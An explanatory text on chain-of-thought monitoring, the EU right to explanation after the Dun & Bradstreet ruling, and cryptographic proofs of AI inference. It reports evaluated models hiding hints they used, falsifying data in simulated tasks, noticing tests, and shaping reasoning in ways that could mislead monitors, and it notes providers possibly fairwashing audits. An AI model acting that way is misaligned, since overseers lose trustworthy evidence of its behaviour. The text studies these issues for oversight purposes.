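Researchers test faithfulness by interfering with the reasoning or the question. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) reworded models' chains of thought or inserted mistakes into them to see whether the answers changed. Models relied on their written reasoning much more on some tasks than others, and on most tasks the reasoning of larger, more capable models was less faithful.

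In another test, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a note that a professor favours option C, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint when it changes the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such tests on reasoning models, which are trained to think at length before answering, and found that the models usually did not mention the hints they had used. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that reasoning models generally gave more faithful accounts of their reasoning than other models did, but not entirely faithful ones.

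*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) says that no single test is enough. Giving the model a hint can expose a justification it made up after settling on an answer. Altering steps in its reasoning can show whether it needed the written reasoning. Rewording the reasoning can show whether the exact words carry information that a reader would miss.

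Reasoning that seems faithful may also omit what a monitor needs to know. Suppose an AI plans a lorry's route and writes that it chose the northern road to avoid roadworks. This may be true, and the route may change if the roadworks disappear. But if the AI also chose that road because the plan leaves out the driver's legally required break, without saying so, a monitor checking the reasoning for such violations would find nothing. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes the same problem in models that appear faithful but omit key factors. For this reason, *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats faithfulness and monitorability as separate properties.

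Early measurements of monitorability were encouraging. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rate how easily a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the output. Several leading models scored highly under normal conditions, with no pressure to mislead a monitor.

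OpenAI uses a more direct test, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). One model does a task, and a monitor answers a question about what the model did, such as whether a hint influenced its answer, which method it used to solve a maths problem, or whether it cheated on a programming task. The score is the share of true cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the cheating and clears 90 per cent of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears none of the honest work.

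The monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and final answers, or all of these. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions. Longer reasoning generally helped too.

### Less to read in 2026

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was considerably harder to monitor through its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some almost empty, that left out the evidence a monitor needed. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the gap mostly closed among the longer ones but remained in two tests. In one, OpenAI added information to health questions. This information influenced Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave a medical justification that appeared independent of it. However, Astra's final answers disclosed the influence more often than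 Sol's did.

Astra could also do far more without writing any reasoning. This weakens the argument that difficult tasks force a model to think in text, because fewer tasks are now difficult enough to do so. The argument still holds for the hardest tasks, since OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text.

OpenAI also measured how often models follow instructions about their chain of thought, such as to write it entirely in lower case. When the chain was about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, Astra followed such instructions 61 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 2 per cent. A model that can shape its reasoning on request could also shape it to influence a monitor, so its chain of thought is weaker evidence of how it reached an answer. These results don't show that Astra conceals anything in ordinary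 use.

The cause is still uncertain. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the chain of thought directly, and it doesn't attribute the greater control to changes in Astra's design. This control grew during training on tasks, along with the ability to work without written reasoning.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, because the model behaved better in tests. In a simulation of 54,218 programming tasks from OpenAI staff, a monitor flagged 34 serious violations by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. But if Astra is harder to monitor, the monitor may have missed more of its violations.

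The outside evaluator Apollo Research found a bigger improvement but was less reassured by it. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how much reasoning Apollo allowed, Astra's chain of thought included a mention that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's aims. It would have had less reason to doubt the results without access to the chain of thought.

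Other companies' models have changed less clearly. Davies and Bearman report that Google found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic found a slight increase in one model's control over its chain of thought. The companies use different tests, so their results are hard to compare.

### What a clean audit is worth

None of these methods can rule out that a model has a wrong aim. A harmless chain of thought proves little when the model can do the relevant reasoning in its activations. Tools that read activations can miss things too. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the natural language autoencoder found fewer signs of test awareness than appeared in the model's written reasoning. This is probably because the researchers applied it at only 50 points in responses thousands of tokens long. Applying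 it at every point would take too much compute for large-scale monitoring.

The reply is that partial evidence about aims is still worth having, especially where answers provide none. Suppose the wholesaler thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its AI looks for whatever the manager will approve. More recommendations that she can judge leave this figure unchanged, because both systems would make the same ones. An audit that detects the wrong aim 15 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm would lower it a little if it found nothing:

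$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.85}{0.05 \times 0.85 + 0.95} \approx 4.3\%.$$

If the audit caught 75 per cent of wrong aims, a clean result would lower the chance of a wrong aim from 5 to 1.3 per cent. An alarm is far more informative. Even if the weaker audit wrongly flagged 3 per cent of good systems, an alarm would raise the chance from 5 to 21 per cent, which would justify a closer look before the AI signed any more contracts.

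A similar argument applies to chain-of-thought monitors. Korbak and colleagues say a chain of thought doesn't have to represent all of a model's reasoning for monitoring it to be useful as an extra layer of protection. In 2026 OpenAI's agents took part in a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said its monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. OpenAI was judging its own tool after the fact, but the incident shows what kind of harm an imperfect monitor might prevent.

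People may treat a clean result as proof that a model is safe. Korbak and colleagues warn of this false sense of safety, and Astra shows how quickly evidence that was good for one model can become weaker for the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Audits that combine evidence from activations, reasoning, training data and behaviour would be harder to pass by luck, though these sources may share blind spots.

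Outsiders can rarely check any of this themselves. Davies and Bearman want companies to report whether people can read a model's reasoning, how faithful it is, how much harmful behaviour monitors miss and how much the reasoning helps monitors. They also want qualified outsiders to see the raw chains of thought and relevant details of the model's design. They found a precedent for each of these disclosures at one or more of the three leading companies, but no company made them all. Companies have reasons to withhold the raw reasoning, since rivals could train models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Even so, several developers gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, access to internal models and their raw chains of thought under agreed terms.

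## A refused phone contract: what European law makes companies explain

METR could read the companies' raw chains of thought because the companies agreed. When an automated system refuses someone a loan or a contract, that person can't negotiate this kind of access, so European law gives them a right to information.

A woman in Austria, identified in court papers as CK, wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The phone company refused because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. D&B gave CK a score and told her it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. But that score indicated very good credit, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

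Austria's data protection authority ordered D&B to explain. D&B went to court, arguing that explaining any more would reveal a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It still sent CK no further information. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, refused because it thought D&B had already told her enough. CK sued again, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what D&B owed her. The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

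### A right to an explanation

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to a copy of their data and to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

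The CJEU had already held in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. When a phone company does so, the credit agency can't object that it only supplies a number and that the phone company makes the decision.

Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, and Gyevnar and colleagues still described the question as contested in 2023. In CK's case, the CJEU held that the right exists. A company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. The main purpose is to let the person contest the decision, which is hard to do without knowing the reasons for it.

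The judges compared how the EU's languages translate "meaningful". The Dutch text uses a word for "useful", the Romanian one for "relevant" and the Polish one for "important". The judges decided that these meanings complement one another, so the information must be both understandable and worth having.

A company therefore can't meet its duty just by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step of the computation. Even if these are complete and accurate, they aren't concise and intelligible. The CJEU thus found that transparency is not enough without explainability, and added that a complicated system does not excuse a company from explaining.

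For a credit profile, the CJEU suggested that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company can find this out by changing the data and running the system again, much as Karvonen and colleagues renamed two inputs to see whether a model's error would disappear. The company could therefore meet this part of the law even if its system is an opaque neural network.

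The requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" means that the explanation must be faithful. D&B's account seems to have failed this requirement, because the score it reported did not match the assessment that led to CK being refused the contract. If the Vienna court confirmed the mismatch, D&B would have to give CK the profile it had used and explain how it had reached that result. CK noticed the problem only because the explanation contradicted the decision. If D&B had sent her an equally unfaithful account with a low score, she might have believed it.

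### What a good explanation would contain

Suppose a credit agency scores a phone company's applicants with this formula:

$$\text{score} = 50 + 2a - 15b - 4c$$

Here $a$ is the number of years the applicant has lived at her address (up to 10), $b$ is the number of unpaid bills on her record, and $c$ is the number of open loans she has beyond the first two. The phone company automatically refuses anyone with fewer than 40 points. Mira moved a year ago and has one unpaid bill and four open loans, so she gets 50 + 2 − 15 − 8 = 29 points.

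The agency could explain this to her as follows:

> We gave you 29 points, and the phone company requires 40. We used three facts about you: you have lived at your address for one year, you left an electricity bill of €85 unpaid in March, and you have four open loans. The unpaid bill counted most against you. Without it, you would have had 44 points, which is enough. If you had lived at your address for seven years, you would have had 41, which is also enough. With two loans instead of four, you would have had only 37.

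Mira can act on this letter. If the previous tenant ran up the electricity bill, she can have her record corrected and should then get the contract. If she withheld payment because the supplier had overcharged her, she can explain that to a human reviewer.

If the agency had told her only that it weighted three facts equally, as D&B told CK about its data, she would not know which of them had counted against her. The formula alone would not help her much either, because it contains neither her data nor the phone company's limit. This formula is simple enough to include in the letter, but a real one might combine hundreds of facts in ways few customers could follow.

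A letter like this can still mislead. An agency that wanted to avoid complaints could stress that Mira would have passed after seven years at her address, and mention the bill only in a long list of other data. Everything in the letter would be true, but Mira might overlook the one fact she could dispute. The agency might also have used a fact it left out of the letter, such as her neighbourhood, and she would have no way to tell.

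An expert whom the Vienna court appointed wanted to close that gap. In the expert's view, D&B should give CK at least:

- the personal data it had used
- the formula
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

D&B should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that this information was accurate. Suppose the list included another applicant who had lived at their address for one year, had one unpaid bill and four loans, and scored 44 points. Mira would then know the agency had left something out.

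Advocate General Richard de la Tour, who advised the CJEU before it ruled, wanted people to be able to understand the explanation and verify that the method and criteria it described had led to the result. He did not think this required companies to reveal their algorithms, but suggested that anonymised examples of similar cases could help people understand a decision.

The judges confirmed that people may check whether the data about them are correct, but they did not adopt his wording on verification or say that an explanation must contain enough for its recipient to test the explanation. The CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise describes only a requirement that people can understand which of their data the company used and how. If the agency secretly used Mira's neighbourhood, it would be breaking the law, but she would probably need an authority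 or a court to find out.

### Who gets to see a trade secret

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula could easily qualify. If it were disclosed, competitors might copy it, and some applicants might learn to raise their score without becoming more likely to pay.

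Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a company's trade secret. The CJEU held that a country may not decide this in advance. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might.

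The company therefore can't decide alone that its secret outweighs the person's rights. Authorities can already demand all the information they need, and their staff are bound by professional secrecy. Weighing the secret against the person's rights must not leave the person with no information.

An authority might let Mira's agency keep the exact points secret but require it to send her the letter. The authority could also put her data into the formula and confirm that the result is 29. Mira would get an explanation, but the formula would be transparent only to the authority. De la Tour expected serious conflicts over trade secrets to be uncommon because he thought people were not entitled to the algorithm.

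Under this arrangement, Mira can't dispute evidence that she isn't allowed to see. The Vienna court asked which rights a person in that position should have, and the CJEU left the answer to the same case-by-case balancing.

### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't cover everyone an AI system affects. For example, they don't apply when a bank employee considers an AI's recommendation along with much other evidence and makes the final decision herself. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers these cases too. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's credit, select job applicants or serve as safety components in products such as medical devices.

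Article 13 requires the provider (the company that develops a high-risk system) to design it so that deployers (the organisations using it) can interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy and known risks. If Mira's agency had bought its scoring system, for example, the provider might use the instructions to warn the agency that scores are unreliable for people who recently moved to the country. Mira would not receive this warning.

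Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They should also be aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. In experiments, though, explanations often made people more likely to accept wrong advice, so a reviewer who can override a score may still not know when to override it.

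Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on her, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right doesn't cover systems for critical infrastructure such as road traffic or the water supply. It applies only where EU law doesn't already grant the same right, so someone in CK's position would still rely mainly on the GDPR.

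### Which duties apply now

In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and the Council postponed Articles 13 and 14. The duties for credit scoring, recruitment and other listed uses will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they will start on 2 August 2028.

The main reason was that companies had no agreed technical standards to follow. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. By then, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

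| Duty | Norm | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Give people a copy of their data (GDPR, Article 15) | Transparency, which makes the data verifiable | Now |
| Explain the logic of an automated decision (GDPR, Article 15) | Explainability | Now |
| Let people contest the decision (GDPR, Article 22) | Accountability | Now |
| Show disputed secrets to an authority or court (CJEU ruling) | Transparency towards the body that judges the company | Now |
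| Help deployers interpret the output (AI Act, Article 13) | Transparency | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Make human oversight possible (AI Act, Article 14) | Closest to verifiability | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Explain individual decisions (AI Act, Article 86) | Explainability | Unclear |

Article 14 comes closest to verifiability because a person who oversees a system needs some way to recognise bad output. But it doesn't require that anyone outside the provider and deployer be able to check whether a particular decision was right.

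The date for Article 86 is unclear because lawmakers did not postpone it along with the others. Under Article 113, which sets the AI Act's dates, it applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the right will probably have little force before then.

Some transparency duties did start in August 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, they cover AI that interacts directly with people, synthetic content, deepfakes and systems that recognise emotions. Someone can learn from these disclosures that she is dealing with AI, but not why it turned her down.

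If a high-risk system is already on the market when the AI Act's postponed duties take effect, they will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private credit agency could therefore keep using a system from 2027 for many years without meeting these duties.

### Is an expert's approval an explanation?

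At least one person has already tried to use Article 86 in court. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) describes a Bulgarian telephone company's claim against a customer over unpaid bills. He argued that Article 86 gave him a right to an explanation because the company calculated its fees automatically. The Bulgarian court sent the CJEU 17 questions about Article 86 and related laws.

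In a second case, C-245/25, the national court asked, in effect, whether verifying an AI's result can replace explaining it. EU Law Radar reports that the court's question was whether a company satisfies Article 86 if an expert has verified the result using professional skill and experience.

The wording of Article 86 suggests that an expert's approval can't replace an explanation, because it describes neither the AI's role nor the main elements of the decision. For a phone bill, a competent recalculation might well be more useful to the customer than an explanation. But a customer who thinks he was billed for someone else's calls needs to see which calls the company charged him for, because an expert who checked only the arithmetic would approve the bill.

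Perhaps neither case will settle the matter. Adam Leon Smith argued in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) that neither could yet succeed under Article 86, and that both had problems besides timing. A program that multiplies minutes by a price is unlikely to be a high-risk AI system, and may not be AI at all.

### An explanation can be good and the decision wrong

Critics argue that these laws give people information without enabling them to tell whether a decision was right. As Gyevnar and colleagues discuss, the legal scholars Edwards and Veale warn of an "illusion of a legal right", in which companies might be free to make poor automated decisions as long as they sent everyone an explanation, even one that nobody could use to challenge the result. Edwards and Veale would rather give people a right to better decisions, for example by making companies assess a system's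 effects on their data rights.

Mira's letter tells her that an unpaid bill counted heavily against her, but not whether people with one unpaid bill are more likely to default. Nor can anyone find out whether the refusal was right in her case, because she never got the contract and so never had the chance to pay or default.

It is possible to check the scoring rule across many customers. Suppose the phone company earns €40 from each customer who pays and loses €200 on each who doesn't. Accepting a group of customers is profitable if the share $p$ who default satisfies

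$$40(1 - p) > 200p,$$

which means that fewer than one in six default. If only 3 per cent of customers with 40 to 44 points default, the company is probably turning away many people just below 40 who would have paid. That would be strong evidence that the limit is too strict. But the evidence is in the company's records, and a letter about Mira's own data would not contain it.

Consumer organisations still have good reasons to want explanations. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that without them people can't tell whether a decision was fair or challenge mistakes. This argument holds for the electricity bill, which Mira would never have known about without an explanation, but it holds less well for the scoring rule, because she could understand the rule perfectly and still not know whether it was any good.

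### Contesting a decision as a way to check it

The best reply to the critics is that Mira doesn't have to do all the checking herself. Gyevnar and colleagues cite the legal scholar Bayamlıoğlu, who emphasises the right to contest a decision and would judge transparency by how much it helps people do so. On this view, an explanation only has to help Mira notice a possible fault. She can then take it to an authority that can demand the formula, examine the default records and appoint an expert, which can make the decision verifiable even if she couldn't check it alone.

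This also divides the work sensibly, because Mira is most likely to know that the bill isn't hers and the authority is better able to examine the formula. If the authority finds a fault in it, everyone the agency scores could benefit from her complaint.

CK's case supports this reply to some extent. Because she contested the decision, the Vienna court found clear signs that D&B's information was contrary to the facts, and its expert worked out what she would need to verify it. But few people would fight as long as she did over a contract for €10 a month. The CJEU ruled more than five years after her victory in October 2019, and the Vienna court still had to decide what D&B must give her, because the CJEU only interprets EU law in such cases.

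The check also depends on someone complaining. CK had a reason to complain, because D&B's score plainly contradicted the refusal. Someone who receives a plausible but false explanation may accept it. If a formula wrongly approves someone for a large loan, she is even less likely to complain, at least until she can't repay it.

Contesting a decision therefore works best against errors of fact, such as a bill that belongs to someone else. It works less well against a poor scoring rule, because a company can use correct data, explain its rule clearly and still predict badly. An authority that checks only whether the company obeyed data protection law may never examine how accurate the predictions are.

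An authority must also make sure that the formula it receives is the one the agency used. A formula that gives Mira 29 points proves little, since the agency could have written it afterwards to fit her score. The expert's list of other people's scores would make this much harder, because an invented formula would have to fit all of them. Alternatively, the agency could commit to a formula before scoring anyone and later prove cryptographically that it had used that formula, without revealing it even to the authority.

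## Proving that a secret procedure was followed

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Accountable Algorithms* that governments and companies use cryptographic proofs to show that their automated decisions follow a fixed rule, even if the rule stays secret. They argued that publishing a program's source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to hold its owner accountable. Even experts can overlook what published code does, as they did with the Heartbleed bug. If the program learned its rule from data, the code shows only how it learned. Someone who fully understands the published code still can't tell whether an agency used it to decide her case.

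### The visa lottery

Their main example is the US State Department's lottery for 50,000 permanent resident visas a year. As they describe it in 2016, officials used a formula set by law to calculate how many applicants to take from each country. A program put each country's applicants in random order and took that number from the top. Officials then checked whether the winners were eligible.

Some applicants suspected the government of picking people it favoured. That suspicion could endanger the winners, because people at home might take a visa as evidence of secret work for the United States. The department had also announced incorrect results in the 2012 lottery because of programming errors and lax management.

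An applicant who loses wants to know that her entry was in the draw, that the order was random and that officials didn't repeat the draw until they liked the result. She can't learn any of this from the code. The program took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so anyone who reran it would get different winners. An official could have run it twenty times and kept the result they liked best without changing the code.

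Publishing the entries would expose people who don't want anyone to know they applied. Publishing entry numbers instead of names would protect them, but officials could give a winning number to a friend after the draw.

### Sealed envelopes

Kroll and colleagues' solution starts with a commitment, which fixes a file, such as the agency's program, without revealing it. The agency can't change the file later without people noticing.

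One way to make a commitment is to use a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string, or to work back from the string to the file. The agency adds a long random key to its file and publishes the resulting string. Without the key, anyone who suspected that the file contained a number between 1 and 1,000 could try each possibility until the string matched. If the agency later reveals the file and the key, anyone can recompute the string and compare it with the published one.

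A commitment alone doesn't stop the agency from committing to nonsense or refusing to reveal what it committed to. With only a commitment, the agency also can't prove anything about the procedure without revealing all of it. A zero-knowledge proof lets the agency show that it followed the procedure while keeping the procedure secret.

### How to prove something without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose Petra claims that she has coloured a map in red, green and blue so that no two neighbouring countries have the same colour. For a large map, this can be extremely hard. She wants to convince Omar without giving away her solution:

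1. Petra shuffles the three colours at random, for example by making every red country blue and every blue country red. She then seals the colour of each country in a separate envelope.
2. Omar picks a border.
3. Petra opens the envelopes for the two countries on either side, and Omar checks that they contain different colours.
4. They start again with a new shuffle and new envelopes.

If the map has 100 borders and Petra's colouring is wrong, Omar has at least a 1 per cent chance of catching her in each round. The chance that she goes undetected for 1,000 rounds is at most $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. Yet Omar learns nothing about her solution, because in each round he sees only two different colours, which the shuffle makes random.

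Computer scientists can translate a claim such as "this sealed program, run on this sealed data, gives this result" into a map of this kind. Real systems use faster methods and replace Omar's choices with numbers that a hash function computes from Petra's commitments. She can't control these numbers, and anyone can check the finished proof without talking to her.

### A lottery for two allotments

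Suppose a council has two allotments to rent out and six people apply. Its program rejects applications that look fake and draws two of the rest. The council keeps its tests for fakes secret so that nobody can get round them. It could run the lottery as follows:

1. Before applications open, the council publishes commitments to its program and to a secret random number, say 4,102.
2. When the six people apply, the council publishes a commitment to each application. Each applicant gets the key to her own, so she can check that it is in the draw.
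3. After the deadline, someone rolls three ten-sided dice in public and gets 377. The program adds this to the secret number to get 4,479, the seed.
4. From the seed and each application, the program calculates a number that looks random but always comes out the same for the same seed. The two lowest numbers win.
5. The council sends each applicant her result with a zero-knowledge proof. It proves that the committed program gave this result when run on the six committed applications with the committed number and the dice roll.

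Inside the council's computer, the draw might look like this:

| Application | Passes the secret tests | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.81 | Not drawn |
| 2 | Yes | 0.14 | Wins |
| 3 | No | – | Rejected |
| 4 | Yes | 0.56 | Not drawn |
| 5 | Yes | 0.37 | Wins |
| 6 | Yes | 0.92 | Not drawn |

Applicant 4 learns only that the program didn't draw her, but she can be confident that it followed the rule the council fixed before she applied. Without the commitments, an official whose niece was among the five genuine applicants could rerun the draw until the niece won, which would take two and a half attempts on average. The dice prevent the council from knowing before the deadline which applications will win, and the council's secret number prevents whoever rolls the dice from choosing the winners.

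Kroll and colleagues suggest much the same for the visa lottery. The State Department would publish its commitments in the government's official journal, and independent organisations or the applicants would contribute to the seed. They stress that an agency must build this in from the start, because it can't fix a badly designed system afterwards.

### The same rule for everyone, fair or not

Such a scheme proves what Kroll and colleagues call procedural regularity, meaning that the agency applied the same rule to everyone and didn't design it to hurt a particular person. But the rule itself may be terrible. If the council's secret tests reject everyone who lives on a certain street, all six proofs will still be valid.

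The data may also be false. If a credit agency counts someone else's unpaid bill against an applicant, a proof would still confirm that the agency applied its formula correctly. The council could enter made-up applicants and give an allotment to a friend whenever one of them won. Kroll and colleagues admit that this is hard to rule out, and point to methods from secure electronic voting.

An agency can also prove some facts about a secret rule, for example that the result would have been the same if the applicant had been a man. But a rule that doesn't use sex can still disadvantage women by using something related to it, such as how long people stay in a job. Someone has to decide what counts as fair before anyone can prove that a rule is fair. A proof also doesn't give reasons, so it can't replace the explanation that European law requires.

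### Which model wrote this answer?

People who pay for an AI model have a similar problem, because they see only its answers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without telling them. The provider could switch to a smaller model when demand is high, cut the model's reasoning time, ignore part of a long prompt, or reuse an answer it had stored for a similar question.

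The provider can rule this out by committing to the model's weights and attaching to each answer a proof that the committed model produced it from the user's prompt. Until recently, generating these proofs took far too long. *DiFR* (2025) cites an estimate of about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, assuming each token needs a separate proof that takes about 13 minutes.

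Newer systems can prove many tokens at once. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) compare several in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, and Solberg (2026) presents another in *Sable* and describes FlashProve, which Anthropic developed. The speeds below come from the systems' developers:

| System | Weights in the model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | One A100 chip | 2.6 |
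| DeepProve | 270 million | Server without a graphics chip | 1.4 |
| Attestable | 31 billion | One H100 chip | 53 |
| Sable | 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 chip | 44 |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, with 16 billion used per token | One H100 chip | 111 |

These speeds are not directly comparable, partly because the systems prove different things. By default, FlashProve checks only the token that follows a text of up to 1,024 tokens, while Sable checks every token of an answer and whether the model stopped where it should have. But Sable doesn't hide the weights, as FlashProve does. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

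With Sable, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, and one processor core can check the proof in 19 seconds. The cost would be trivial for a medical report but large for a free chatbot with millions of users.

Proofs can also make the model slightly worse. They require exact whole-number arithmetic, but models normally use rounded decimals, whose sum can depend on the order in which a chip adds them. Solberg therefore converted the model to whole numbers. In 13.7 per cent of cases, the converted model's first choice for the next token differed from the original's. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, it scored 81.8 per cent instead of 83.2.

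Song tries to avoid this loss by leaving the model unchanged and proving only random samples of its computation, allowing a margin for rounding. But at the default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation every time and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also proves samples and reports a single run on a model with 70 billion weights.

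None of these proofs shows that the advice is good, only that it came from the advertised model.

### Cheaper ways to check

Secure hardware is much faster. A special chip runs the model in a protected area and signs a statement about which program it ran. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a related use, in which only servers that prove they are trustworthy can read users' data. Song's objection is that users then have to trust the chip's manufacturer, its secret keys and its defences against tampering. That may be acceptable for a company checking its cloud provider, but less so for a government checking a rival that makes its own chips.

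Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose a spot check in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. The provider commits to the value of every neuron in the network. The checker starts at a random output neuron and uses the committed weights to test whether that neuron's value follows from the neurons that feed into it. Then she picks one of those feeding neurons at random and repeats the test until she reaches the input.

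The first idea was to test single neurons anywhere in the network. But when a provider used the wrong model, the discrepancies mostly appeared in the late layers, so a test in an early layer would probably have missed them. Following a path back to the input takes the provider milliseconds instead of minutes. This method is good at detecting a model that behaves very differently from the promised one, but it can't be relied on to detect small changes. It also reveals some of the network's values.

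A company can also let an outside auditor examine its model in confidence. The auditor can ask questions that nobody has stated mathematically, but can't easily tell whether users get the same model. Volkswagen programmed its engines to defeat emissions tests, and an AI company could similarly show auditors an unbiased model and give users a biased one. Anchuri and colleagues call this fairwashing. Proofs would make fairwashing much harder, since the auditor could examine the committed model once and users could then check that the same model answered them.

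### Proofs about training

Training is harder to prove because it consists of many steps, each of which changes the weights. In a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a system called Kaizen needed almost 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with only 10 million weights.

Proofs of fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model, can already cover much larger models if most of the weights stay fixed. Xia and colleagues cite a system that needs two to four minutes to prove each training step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself takes. At that speed, proving 1,000 steps would take roughly one and a half to three days. Nobody has come close to proving the complete training of a leading model.

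Liang and colleagues therefore have the developer prove how the finished model performs instead of how it was trained. The auditor and the developer first agree on a measure, such as how well the model predicts medical texts or refuses dangerous requests. The developer then commits to the weights, the auditor chooses the test questions, and the developer proves the model's score without revealing the weights. As in the allotment lottery, the order matters, because a developer who knew the questions beforehand could train the model on them.

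Such a proof would take an estimated 41 to 59 seconds for models with just over a billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These figures are sums of times for separate parts of the calculation, not measurements of a complete audit. A good score is also weak evidence of how the model would behave when it isn't taking a test.

Auditors may also want to know about the training data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later request calculations on both, such as how many times a certain book appears in the data. But a developer could commit to falsely labeled data, such as pirated books marked as licensed. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) certifies a model relative to its committed data and explicitly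 excludes forged data from its protections.

### Is refusing to prove something a confession?

The idea that AI developers should make checkable claims about themselves owes much to a 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues, which grew out of a workshop the year before. Companies had published many ethical principles that outsiders couldn't enforce. The report compares AI with flying, where passengers trust the laws, institutions and technology behind airline safety, not the airlines' publicity. Its ten recommendations include outside audits, rewards for people who find safety flaws, records that investigators can follow after an accident, and secure hardware. Brundage and colleagues also hope that companies will feel less pressure to cut corners if they can verify that their competitors aren't doing so.

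A 2026 essay, *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable*, goes much further, arguing that companies and governments have no right to refuse a check that demonstrably exposes none of their legitimate secrets, and that refusing one is "a confession". Its best example is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 after secretly spending billions of dollars of its customers' deposits. FTX had not adopted the kind of cryptographic proof that other exchanges, such as Kraken, used to show that they held their customers' money without revealing individual balances.

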